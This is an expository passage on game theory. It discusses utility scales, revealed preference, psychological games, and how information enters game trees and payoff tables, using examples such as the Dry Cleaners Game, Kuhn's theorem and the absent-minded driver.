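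The second assumption excludes any pleasure in gambling itself. Luce and Raiffa mention wheels of chance in Paris whose prizes were tickets in the National Lottery. A person who likes suspense might well prefer such a wheel to a single draw with the same odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew about this limitation, but thought that removing it would take a more refined psychology than economists had.

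When the statistician Leonard Savage worked through an example by Maurice Allais, his own choices were inconsistent with the axioms of expected utility, and he changed them. That was reasonable if the axioms are advice about how to choose, but if they are meant to describe how people choose, his first answers are evidence against the axioms.

### Zero, unit and other people

The choice of 1 and 0 for the best and worst prizes was arbitrary. Any positive linear change, u′ = au + b with a > 0, gives an equally good set of utilities. For example, doubling the utilities above and subtracting 0.4 turns 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 into 1.6, 0.8, 0 and −0.4. The averages for the two lotteries change from 0.45 and 0.48 to 0.50 and 0.56, so the second is still higher. Only changes of this kind keep the averages in line with her preferences among all lotteries. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same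 way, since they differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree.

Each player's payoffs are on a separate scale, so they can't be compared between players. If we multiplied all of suspect 2's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 100, mutual silence would give suspect 1 a payoff of 2 and suspect 2 a payoff of 200, but the game would be the same. The larger numbers wouldn't mean that suspect 2 cares more about prison, and the sum of the two payoffs wouldn't measure the benefit to the pair.

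Luce and Raiffa compare the problem of comparing utilities between people to that of two people who own measuring sticks marked in different units and can send each other only numbers. If one describes an object and the other builds it, the copy will be the right size only by luck. They could fix this by each measuring the span of a hand, but nobody has found a similar common reference for utility. One proposal assigns 1 to each person's best outcome and 0 to their worst. Luce and Raiffa are unconvinced, because the dollar in a one-dollar bet between a rich man and a poor man would then count equally for both.

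It is less clear whether differences on one person's scale measure how strongly that person feels. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagine someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk. If she would rather have coffee than an even chance of tea or milk, they find it plausible that the step from milk to coffee is bigger for her than the step from coffee to tea. Hausman also takes expected utility to indicate the intensity of preferences. Luce and Raiffa disagree. In their example, a man who dislikes risk is indifferent between paying $9 and an even chance of paying $10 or nothing. His utilities for paying nothing, $9 and $10 are then 1, ½ and 0. Paying $9 instead of $10 raises his utility as much as paying nothing instead of $9, but few people would say that he is as glad to save one dollar as to save nine. His utilities reflect both his feelings about money and his feelings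 about risk, and finding an equilibrium doesn't require separating the two.

### What order alone settles

In Osborne's coordination game, where each player chooses B or C, the players' rankings of the outcomes determine the pure equilibria but not the mixed one. If matching on C pays x, each player chooses B with probability x/(1 + x) in the mixed equilibrium. Raising x from 2 to 5 leaves the rankings unchanged but raises this probability from 2/3 to 5/6. The chance that both players choose C, the outcome they both like best, falls from 1/9 to 1/36.

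If we keep only the rankings, there are finitely many games with two players and two actions each. Suppose there are no ties. Player 1 can then rank the four cells in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and so can player 2, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 tables. Many of these differ only in the names of the actions. Swapping the rows, the columns or both turns any table into three others that describe the same situation, and without ties these four tables are always different. That leaves 576 ÷ 4 = 144 games.

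It shouldn't matter either which person we call player 1. Exchanging the players turns most of the 144 games into a different game, but a symmetric game turns into itself. In a symmetric table, player 1's ranking fixes player 2's, so there are 24 such tables. Renaming both players' actions together turns each of these tables into another, so they represent 12 games. The other 132 games form 66 pairs, which leaves 66 + 12 = 78 distinct games.

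Rapoport and Guyer derived the count of 78 games in 1966, according to *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023). The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the 12 symmetric games. In 2005, Goforth and Robinson arranged all 144 games in a 12 × 12 "periodic table" with similar games next to each other (*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, 2023). Allowing ties raises the count from 78 to 726 (*Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games*, 2024). If the sizes of the payoffs also matter, there are infinitely many games (*Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, 2019).

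Best responses in pure strategies depend on only part of the ranking. Player 1 chooses the row, so only player 1's payoff comparisons within each column matter. *Ising model versus normal form game* (2009) uses this to classify two-by-two games. In each column the top row is better, the bottom row is better, or they tie, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 patterns for player 1 and 9 × 9 = 81 for both players. Renaming the actions and players reduces these to 15. Without ties, only four kinds remain. In the first, both players have a dominant action, and in the second, only one does. If neither does, either both players can play best responses at once, as the concert-goers can, or one wants to match and the other to differ, as in Matching Pennies.

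### Same best responses, different game

Since only comparisons within a column matter to player 1's choice, we can add any amount to a whole column of player 1's payoffs without changing the best responses. In symbols, let h(a₋ᵢ) be an amount that depends only on what the others do. Then

[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + h(a₋ᵢ)] − [uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + h(a₋ᵢ)] = uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

so player i gains or loses exactly as much as before by switching from bᵢ to aᵢ. This is also true when the others randomise, because the average of h is the same whatever player i does. All the Nash equilibria survive, including the mixed ones. Game theorists call two games related in this way strategically equivalent, and they usually also allow a change in each player's unit.

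The players may still feel quite differently about the result. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma and subtract 2 from each suspect's payoff whenever the other stays quiet:

| | Suspect 2: Quiet | Suspect 2: Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1: Quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Suspect 1: Fink** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Fink still strictly dominates Quiet by 1, so both suspects still fink. But each now gets 1 when both fink and 0 when both stay quiet, so there is no longer a dilemma. The suspects would have signed a binding agreement to stay quiet in the original game, but neither would want one here. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell the two games apart.

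### Is payoff maximisation a tautology?

Game theorists assume that each player picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Luce and Raiffa take this assumption to be "entirely tautological", because they use it to define "preference" and not to predict behaviour. On their reading, if a player picks an option with a lower expected payoff, the modeller has written down the wrong numbers. The alternative is to find out people's preferences separately, for example by asking them, and then test whether they act accordingly. Luce and Raiffa thought this would be easier for experimenters, but said that people don't always act on the preferences found this way.

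In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tied preference to choice in order to rid the theory of consumer choice of anything unobservable. His central consistency condition is that someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y but not x from a set that includes both. If a person's choices from every set of options meet this condition, we can use them to construct a complete and transitive ranking, and the person always chooses the highest-ranked options available. In the strongest form of this "revealed preference" theory, a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices.

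The game theorist Ken Binmore reads payoffs this way, and the philosopher Aki Lehtinen quotes him at length in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011). Binmore asks what Adam would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma if he knew that Eve had chosen to cooperate. If Adam would defect, we write a larger payoff for defecting than for cooperating in that case. We fill in his other two payoffs by asking what he would do if he knew that Eve had defected. Because the numbers only record Adam's answers, Binmore calls it "nonsense" to say that he defects because the payoff is greater. On this reading, if Adam cooperates, the game he is playing is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

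Amartya Sen objected to using the word "preference" for such different motives. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, where someone keeps a promise or follows a principle although another option would leave them better off. If "preference" covers both, the claim that people maximise their payoffs is safe but uninformative. The claim is more informative if the word covers only what people think is good for themselves, but then it is often false. Binmore answers that the modeller should include both motives in the payoffs before analysing the game. Hausman also uses "preference" in the broad sense. In his example, Bonnie would like to go out with her friends but stays at home because she has promised to babysit. Most people would say that she acted against her preference, whereas an economist would say that, all things considered, she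 preferred to stay in.

The drawback of this broad usage is that the more detail we put into the outcomes, the harder it is to show that anyone is inconsistent. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle. To block this move, Hausman turns to John Broome's proposal to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. But this requires a view about what it is rational to want, which the axioms don't supply.

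Hausman disagrees with Binmore about whether choices can define preferences. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he could have eloped with her, and if his choice defined his preference, he would prefer death to eloping. We need to know what he believed to infer his preference from his choice. Hausman had already called for abandoning revealed preference in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), where he argued that games show the problem especially vividly. His example in the later work is Darcy's first proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy likes it best if Elizabeth accepts, second best if he doesn't propose, and least if she refuses. The game is incomplete without this ranking, but Darcy never chooses between her acceptance and her refusal, so his choices can't directly show which of the two he prefers.

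The same is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A table with four cells has six pairs of cells, and each player can choose between the cells in only two of those pairs. Binmore's two questions cover Adam's two pairs. They would get the same answers in the original game and in the version where both suspects prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so they can't establish that there is a dilemma. For that we would have to offer Adam a choice between both cooperating and both defecting, which he never has in the game. Lehtinen adds that even Binmore's questions describe a different situation, in which Adam already knows what Eve has done.

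Lehtinen nevertheless agrees with Binmore that a rational player defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and that if someone cooperates, the payoff table is missing something. But this follows from dominance once the payoffs correctly represent the players' preferences. The useful part of Binmore's position is the rule that a modeller should fix the payoffs before the analysis and not change them during it, and this rule doesn't depend on revealed preference.

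Philosophers have recently defended revealed preference. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2021) concedes that the theory has to refer to beliefs, but only to specify the options an agent is choosing between. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, we can record that he chose avocado cream. Hausman replies that we then can't observe even a choice without knowing what the person believes, and that the purpose of the theory was to avoid unobservable things.

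Another objection is that a pattern in someone's choices can't explain those same choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation, and that bringing many cases under one pattern can explain them. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the recent defences. He considers a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. If we have watched her only on ordinary days, a utility function that always puts coffee first fits every choice we have seen but is wrong about how she decides. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also defend preferences as real states of mind, and compare them to electrons, which scientists cannot observe directly either. For games, at least, this view has the better case, since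 most of the comparisons in a payoff table concern choices the player never gets to make.

### Dollars, altruism and spite

Luce and Raiffa define a player's payoff over the whole outcome, including what happens to everyone else. Altruism and spite therefore belong in the payoff function, and a rational player can have either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed, for simplicity, that everyone wants money and that money is the same as satisfaction. An experimenter makes the same assumption if she pays her subjects in dollars, enters the dollar amounts in the payoff table, and treats an unexpected choice as a mistake.

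Suppose two subjects play for $2 each if both choose Quiet, $1 each if both choose Fink, and $3 for the one who finks alone, with nothing for the other. Each values a dollar for the other person at w dollars of their own. A subject's payoffs are then:

| | Other: Quiet | Other: Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 2 + 2w | 3w |
| **Fink** | 3 | 1 + w |

If w is 0, these are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If w is more than ½, Quiet is better in both columns, so it strictly dominates Fink. With w at 0.6, Quiet gives 3.2 against 3 in the first column and 1.8 against 1.6 in the second. A spiteful subject has a negative w. At −1 she cares only about the difference between her sum and the other player's. Fink still dominates, but her payoff is 0 whether both stay quiet or both fink. These dollar amounts produce a Prisoner's Dilemma only if w is between −1 and ½.

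Jörgen Weibull argued in *Testing Game Theory* (2004) that experimenters who say their subjects violate the theory are usually premature, because they know what they paid the subjects but not how the subjects ranked the outcomes. Hausman similarly thinks in *Rational belief and social interaction* (2003) that puzzling experiments often show how hard game theory is to test.

An experimenter who can choose w after seeing each result can explain any result, so a fair test must measure preferences separately. One difficulty is that if a subject's utility isn't linear in money, average dollar payoffs don't correctly represent her preferences over risky outcomes, even if she is entirely selfish. The experimenter can instead pay her in chances to win a fixed prize. If her preferences satisfy the axioms and she cares only about whether she wins, her utility is proportional to her chance of winning.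 This method accounts for her attitude to risk but not for her feelings about the other subject's chances.

Early attempts to measure utilities were difficult even without a second player. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) worked out people's utilities from a few indifferences and then predicted their choices among other gambles. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) needed an event that their subjects would treat as an even chance, but many obvious candidates with a probability of one half didn't work. Luce and Raiffa, who report both studies, thought there was no hope of measuring utilities this way outside the laboratory. Lehtinen, citing Weibull, observes that game theorists usually postulate the payoffs instead of trying to measure them.

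### When the payoff depends on what people expect

Even a perfect measurement of how someone ranks the outcomes may not be enough to determine the payoffs. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs depend on beliefs as well as actions. In one of their examples, a woman can send a friend flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him, so she wants to send whichever she thinks he doesn't expect.

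Let q be the probability she thinks he assigns to flowers. Her payoff is 1 − q from sending flowers and q from sending chocolates. Suppose that in equilibrium his expectations are correct and she knows what they are. Then she can't send flowers for certain, because q would be 1 and chocolates would be better. She can't send chocolates for certain either, because q would be 0 and flowers would be better. The only equilibrium is for her to choose each gift with probability 1/2.

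No ordinary payoff function can produce this result. Only she has a choice, so the function would have to give one number for flowers and one for chocolates. If the numbers differ, she always sends the gift with the higher number. If they are equal, every mixture is an equilibrium, not just the one that gives each gift a probability of one half. More detailed outcomes, such as "flowers when he expected chocolates", don't help as long as the payoff function takes only actions as its input, because her action doesn't determine what he expected.

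Luce and Raiffa had noticed a related problem in 1957. They imagined two people who have to exchange money according to the result of an experiment. One is sensitive to the other's feelings, so he would rather receive $10 by chance than take it outright. This preference conflicts with the sixth assumption, because he may prefer a smaller chance of the better prize to a larger one. They suggested describing the outcomes more fully. This works if the probabilities are part of a fixed gamble, but in a game they may depend on what the players expect of one another.

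Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti let payoffs depend on players' beliefs as well as their actions, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In an equilibrium, every player does the best they can given these beliefs, and all the beliefs are correct. They proved that at least one equilibrium exists if the players have finitely many actions and the payoffs change continuously with the beliefs.

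Guilt can work in the same way in the money version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each subject cares only about her own dollars and about not disappointing the other. If she thinks the other expects her to stay quiet with probability q, her payoff falls by 2q when she finks. Against Quiet, she gets 2 by staying quiet and 3 − 2q by finking. Against Fink, she gets 0 by staying quiet and 1 − 2q by finking. Quiet is better in both cases if q is more than ½, and Fink is better in both if q is less. If everyone expects silence, both stay quiet, and if everyone expects finking, both fink. Either expectation proves correct, so both outcomes are equilibria, even though the available actions and the dollar amounts are the same in each case.

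## Where does the information go when a game is written as a table?

Rasmusen names four elements of a game, but the formal definition lists only players, what each can do, and payoffs. The fourth element, information, is included in what each player can do. If a player will learn something before choosing, we list that player's possible plans, each specifying an action for everything the player might learn. A player who will learn more has more plans to choose from, so the table has more rows or columns.

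### The game tree

The extensive form, or game tree, shows information openly. The mathematician Harold Kuhn gave what became the standard definition in 1953. He thought that a geometrical model clarified "the delicate problem of information", as Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, recall. Luce and Raiffa paraphrase his definition, which has these parts:

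- a finite tree, whose branching points (nodes) are occasions for a choice and whose branches are the options, with one node marked as the start
- a label on each node for the player who chooses there, or for chance
- a probability for each branch at a chance node
- a division of each player's nodes into information sets
- a matching of the branches at different nodes of the same information set
- a payoff for each player at every end point

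In the Dry Cleaners Game, the tree starts with NewCleaner choosing whether to enter or stay out. Each branch leads to a node where OldCleaner sets a low or high price, and each of those branches leads to Nature's choice between a recession and normal times. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 end points, one for each cell in the game's two payoff tables.

An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. OldCleaner has two nodes, one after NewCleaner enters and one after it stays out. If OldCleaner sees what NewCleaner did, each node is its own information set. If OldCleaner has to print its price list before it finds out, the two nodes form a single information set, shown by a dotted line around them. The game trees for the two cases are otherwise identical.

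All the nodes in an information set must belong to one player and offer the same options. If one node had three options and another had two, the player could tell them apart by counting the options. When an action is possible at only one of the nodes, Slantchev (2009), in *Game Theory: Elements of Basic Models*, suggests letting the player attempt it at every node in the set and having the attempt fail where the action is impossible. Luce and Raiffa add a third condition, that no information set contains two nodes on the same path through the tree. They adopt it because real games seem to meet it and it simplifies the theory.

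A game has perfect information if every information set contains just one node, as in chess. Two nodes count as different if different moves led to them, even when the position on the board is the same, which makes trees enormous. Chance moves can also make trees enormous, since shuffling a pack of 52 cards is a single move with about 8 × 10⁶⁷ branches.

### Plans for an umpire

Let Hᵢ be the collection of player i's information sets, and let A(h) be the set of actions available at information set h. A strategy for player i is a function sᵢ that assigns an action sᵢ(h) in A(h) to every h in Hᵢ. Because sᵢ takes information sets as its input, it can't give different actions at two nodes the player can't tell apart, so the strategy set reflects what the player knows.

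If OldCleaner sees whether NewCleaner has entered, it has two information sets and a choice of two prices at each. Rasmusen lists the resulting 2 × 2 = 4 strategies: always charge the high price, always charge the low price, charge the high price only after entry, or charge the low price only after entry. If OldCleaner doesn't see whether NewCleaner has entered, it has one information set and two strategies.

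Luce and Raiffa imagine an umpire who collects a strategy from each player and then plays the game without them. Their example is the card game Gops, cut down to three cards per suit. Each player holds a 1, a 2 and a 3, and a third suit lies shuffled on the table. The umpire turns up the cards in the third suit one at a time. Each time, both players put down a card, and the higher card takes the one on the table. The player who takes the larger total wins.

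Suppose player 1 submits the plan "play 2 for a 1, 3 for a 2, and 1 for a 3". Player 2's plan is to match the first card turned up, then play the larger of their two remaining cards if player 1 opened with a 3 and the smaller one otherwise. If the deck comes up 2, 1, 3, player 1 plays 3, 2, 1 and player 2 plays 2, 3, 1. Player 1 takes the 2, player 2 takes the 1, and nobody takes the 3, so player 1 wins. Of the six possible orders of the deck, player 1 wins in one, loses in two and draws in three. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, player 1's expected payoff from this pair of plans is −1/6, which the umpire could calculate before play began.

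A strategy must cover every information set, even those that the strategy itself prevents the player from reaching. Suppose NewCleaner could quit the town again if it entered and met a low price. Its strategies would then be "enter, and quit if the price is low", "enter, and stay if the price is low", "stay out, but quit if I had entered and the price were low", and "stay out, but stay in business if I had entered and the price were low". Slantchev keeps the last two, odd as they sound, because NewCleaner can't tell whether staying out is best without knowing what would follow entry, which depends partly on what it would do itself. OldCleaner's choice of price also depends on what NewCleaner would do. These two strategies give identical rows in the table. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Representation of Games* also describes reduced strategies, which leave out instructions that the player's own plan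 makes irrelevant.

The number of strategies a player has is the product of the numbers of options at each of their information sets. In Luce and Raiffa's example, a player with ten information sets and ten options at each has 10¹⁰ strategies, although each strategy can be written as just ten numbers.

### The Dry Cleaners Game as a table

To turn a tree into a table, we list every player's strategies and work out the expected payoffs for each profile s. In symbols,

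Uᵢ(s) = the sum, over all end points z, of P(z | s) × uᵢ(z),

where P(z | s) is the probability that play reaches z when everyone follows s. Without chance moves, one end point has probability 1 and the sum is just the payoff there.

In the Dry Cleaners Game, only Nature's move is random, and neither firm learns about it in time to react. We can therefore average over recession and normal times first. If NewCleaner stays out and OldCleaner charges the high price, OldCleaner expects 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 240 = 282. With the low price, it expects 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−10) = 32. The payoffs after entry are the 82s, the −118 and the −68 we found when we considered whether NewCleaner should treat its rival's choice as a coin flip.

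| | OldCleaner: low price | OldCleaner: high price |
|---|---|---|
| **NewCleaner: enter** | −118, −68 | 82, 82 |
| **NewCleaner: stay out** | 0, 32 | 0, 282 |

If OldCleaner has to set its price without knowing whether NewCleaner has entered, this is the normal form. The high price strictly dominates the low one because it gives OldCleaner 82 rather than −68 if NewCleaner enters, and 282 rather than 32 if NewCleaner stays out. NewCleaner's best response to the high price is to enter, so the only equilibrium is entry with a high price.

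If OldCleaner sees the entry decision first, as in Rasmusen's order of play, it has four strategies and the table has four columns:

| | Always high | High only after entry | Low only after entry | Always low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 82, 82 | 82, 82 | −118, −68 | −118, −68 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 282 | 0, 32 | 0, 282 | 0, 32 |

We fill in each cell by following the plan. If NewCleaner enters and OldCleaner's plan is "low only after entry", the price is low, so the payoffs are −118 and −68. If NewCleaner stays out against the same plan, the price is high, and the payoffs are 0 and 282.

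There are now three equilibria in pure strategies. In two of them, NewCleaner enters and OldCleaner's plan is either "always high" or "high only after entry". Play is the same in both, since the plans differ only in what OldCleaner would have done if NewCleaner had stayed out. In the third, OldCleaner plans a low price only after entry, and NewCleaner stays out. NewCleaner would lose 118 by entering, and OldCleaner can't improve on 282, so neither gains by switching alone.

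OldCleaner can deter entry without being certain to start a price war. If it charges the high price when NewCleaner stays out, and plans to respond to entry with a low price with a probability of at least 0.41, NewCleaner has no reason to enter. This is the same 41% threshold as before, but there the probability was NewCleaner's guess about its rival's price, and here it is part of OldCleaner's strategy. Whether NewCleaner should believe the threat is a separate question, because carrying it out would cost OldCleaner money.

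The firms, their moves and the profits are the same in both tables. When OldCleaner can't see the entry decision, it can't make its price depend on entry, so it has no plan that punishes only entry.

### What "simultaneous" means

Game theorists often call a game in normal form a simultaneous-move game, but the players need not act at the same moment. Slantchev counts five possible timings in Matching Pennies. Either player may go first and let the other see the coin, either may go first and hide it, or both may move at once. The two timings with a hidden coin and the one with simultaneous moves are the same game, because if player 1 put a coin under a cup an hour ago, player 2 knows no more about it than if player 1 were choosing now.

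A tree has to show one player moving first, so a simultaneous game needs an information set that joins the other player's nodes. Either player can go first in the tree. The small Dry Cleaners table would be the same if OldCleaner printed its price list in March and NewCleaner signed a lease in June without seeing it.

The larger table also describes a simultaneous choice, although OldCleaner moves second and sees what NewCleaner did. The firms choose their strategies independently, and each of OldCleaner's four plans includes a response to each entry decision NewCleaner could make. The same table would describe a game in which OldCleaner gives its lawyer one of four sealed instructions before NewCleaner decides. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that each tree has one normal form, apart from the labels, but many trees can have the same one.

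Slantchev gives another example of how the table grows when a player sees more. The first player proposes one of three ways to divide two identical objects, and the second accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, both get nothing. If the second player hears the proposal before answering, a strategy needs a yes or no for each proposal, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies, such as "accept an even split or both objects, but refuse to be left with none". If they have to answer without hearing the proposal, they have only two strategies, "yes" and "no", and the table shrinks from 24 cells to 6.

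### Knowing what Nature did

Players' information about chance enters the table in the same way. If both cleaning firms knew whether a recession was coming, NewCleaner would have two information sets and four strategies. OldCleaner would have four information sets, one for each combination of the economy and the entry decision, and 2⁴ = 16 strategies. The table would have 64 cells instead of 8.

In the version of the game where a recession costs each operating firm 120, this makes a difference to what NewCleaner does. If OldCleaner always charges the high price, NewCleaner's four plans have these expected payoffs:

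- always enter: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64
- enter only in normal times: 0.7 × 100 = 70
- enter only in a recession: 0.3 × (−20) = −6
- never enter: 0

Without the news, NewCleaner can choose only the first or last of these plans. The news is worth 6 to NewCleaner because it makes the second plan available.

In many games one player knows something that another doesn't. In a card game that Slantchev borrows from the economist Roger Myerson, two players each put a dollar in a pot. Player 1 draws a card, which is equally likely to be red or black, looks at it, and either folds or raises by adding another dollar. If player 1 folds, both see the card, and player 1 takes the pot if it is red and player 2 if it is black. If player 1 raises, player 2 can pass, which gives player 1 the pot, or meet the raise with another dollar, in which case the colour again determines the winner.

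Player 1 can choose a different action for each card colour and so has four strategies. Player 2 can't see the card and so has only two. The table shows player 1's expected winnings, which are player 2's expected losses.

| | Player 2: meet | Player 2: pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise on both colours** | 0 | 1 |
| **Raise only on red** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Raise only on black** | −0.5 | 1 |
| **Fold on both colours** | 0 | 0 |

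For instance, if player 1 raises only on red and player 2 meets, player 1 wins 2 on a red card and loses 1 on a black one, for an average of 0.5.

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 raises on both colours with probability 1/3 and only on red with probability 2/3, while player 2 meets with probability 2/3. Player 1 then wins a third of a dollar on average, and this advantage comes entirely from seeing a card that player 2 can't see. If neither player could see the card, player 2 could hold player 1's average winnings to zero by always meeting. If both could see it, player 1 would win a dollar on red and lose one on black, again averaging zero.

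### Drawing one plan or randomising at each turn

Most card players would describe that equilibrium by saying that player 1 always raises on red and bluffs on black a third of the time, rather than as a random draw between two complete plans. Their description is a behaviour strategy, which gives a separate probability distribution over the options at each information set. Luce and Raiffa repeat Kuhn's comparison with a library, in which each pure strategy is a book with one page for every information set and one instruction on each page. Someone who uses a mixed strategy picks a book at random and follows it throughout, while someone who uses a behaviour strategy has a single book with probabilities on every page and randomises afresh at each one.

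Kuhn proved that mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent if the player has perfect recall, meaning that at each move they remember everything they knew and did at their earlier moves. For every mixed strategy, there is then a behaviour strategy that matches the probability it gives to each end point, whatever the other players do. To find the behaviour strategy at an information set, we take the plans whose earlier choices allow play to get there, and give each action the share of their total probability that belongs to plans choosing that action. Suppose NewCleaner has the option of quitting, and uses "enter, and quit if the price is low" with probability 0.2, "enter, and stay" with probability 0.4, and plans that keep it out with probability 0.4. The equivalent behaviour strategy is to enter with probability 0.6 and, after a low price, to quit with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

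A mixed strategy for the player with 10¹⁰ plans requires almost ten billion probabilities, but a behaviour strategy requires only nine at each of ten information sets, or 90 in all. For two-player games with perfect recall in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel found a way to compute optimal behaviour strategies without writing out the table. The size of the calculation is proportional to the size of the tree.

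Kuhn also proved the converse, that the equivalence holds in general only with perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most major textbooks omit the converse.

Bridge shows how recall can fail. If we treat two partners as one player, that player knows one hand of cards when the first partner moves and has "forgotten" it when the second one does. In a smaller example, two partners and an opponent sit in separate rooms, and each calls heads or tails. The partners win if their calls agree with each other and differ from the opponent's. With a mixed strategy, they toss a coin beforehand to decide between "both heads" and "both tails". Their calls always agree, and they win half the time whatever the opponent does. With a behaviour strategy, each tosses a coin alone. Their calls agree only half the time, so they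 win a quarter of the time, and no other pair of separate probabilities guarantees more. If the second partner could hear the first, she could repeat the call, and a behaviour strategy would do as well as a mixed one. In Luce and Raiffa's example of a forgetful player, a mixed strategy guarantees an average of ½, while the behaviour strategy derived from it gives 0.

The mixed strategy does better because the second partner knows which plan they drew, so she knows what the first partner called even though her information set does not distinguish the two possibilities. The thesis *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows that when perfect recall fails, strategies can contain information that the information sets do not include. Adding that information to the information sets restores perfect recall.

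Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to players who are unaware of some of the moves in the game. The equivalence still follows from perfect recall, provided that players don't fill gaps in their awareness with false beliefs about what has happened. The converse fails in general, and Foo and Schipper prove it only under the assumption that a player's awareness stays the same throughout any one play.

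### The absent-minded driver

When the partners randomise separately, they coordinate too little. With a different failure of memory, randomising at each turn can achieve what no mixture of plans can. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

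Both intersections are therefore in one information set, although one comes after the other on the same road, which breaks Luce and Raiffa's third condition. The driver has two pure strategies. "Exit" takes him off at the first intersection and gives 0, and "continue" takes him to the motel and gives 1. A mixed strategy picks one of these at the start of the journey, so it never gets him home, and his expected payoff is at most 1.

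Suppose instead that he randomises afresh at each intersection and exits with probability x. He gets home with probability (1 − x)x and reaches the motel with probability (1 − x)², so his expected payoff is

4(1 − x)x + (1 − x)² = 1 + 2x − 3x².

Tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. The best choice is to exit with probability x = 1/3, which gives 4/3. No mixed strategy is equivalent to this behaviour strategy, so a table with the rows "exit" and "continue" leaves out the driver's best strategy, even if he can mix the rows. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with proving in 1957 that this can happen to a lone decision-maker only if one information set contains two points on the same path. Without such absent-mindedness, some pure strategy is always at least as good as any behaviour strategy.

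Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in what the driver thinks on the road. Suppose he can't randomise and has sensibly planned to continue. When he comes to an intersection, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets from his plan. He now wants to exit, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed. He still wants to change his plan if he can randomise. If he plans to exit with probability 1/3, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the probability that he is at the first should be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now chooses a new exit probability for this intersection and any later one, the best is 2/3 rather than 1/3.

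Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, called the example provocative and worth having but denied that it contains a paradox. They argued that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ without being inconsistent. Whether they are right depends largely on what the driver can decide at an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the best plan is consistent if we treat him as separate selves, each controlling one decision and taking the others as given. If his other self exits with probability 1/3, exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. This seems the better account of his position, since a man who won't remember the present intersection can't make a new decision here and carry it to the next one. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The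 Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that they had aimed to expose major problems in the usual model of imperfect recall. The exchange partly supports them, because with perfect recall nobody has to ask whether a player makes a decision at an information set or only carries one out there.

### Information without a tree

Both the tree and the plans assume that we know who moves before whom. Heymann and colleagues describe games without fixing an order, using an idea that the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published in 1971. They start with every combination of actions that Nature and the decision-makers might take. For each decision-maker, they then specify which of these combinations that person can tell apart when choosing. A strategy is a rule that gives the same action for any two combinations the person can't tell apart.

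The Dry Cleaners Game has eight combinations of entry decision, price and state of the economy. NewCleaner can't tell any of them apart, so it has one group of eight and two strategies. If OldCleaner sees the entry decision, it has two groups of four, one with entry and one without, so it has four strategies, as before. We can infer that NewCleaner moves first, though the description doesn't state it, because OldCleaner couldn't know about a decision that NewCleaner hadn't made yet.

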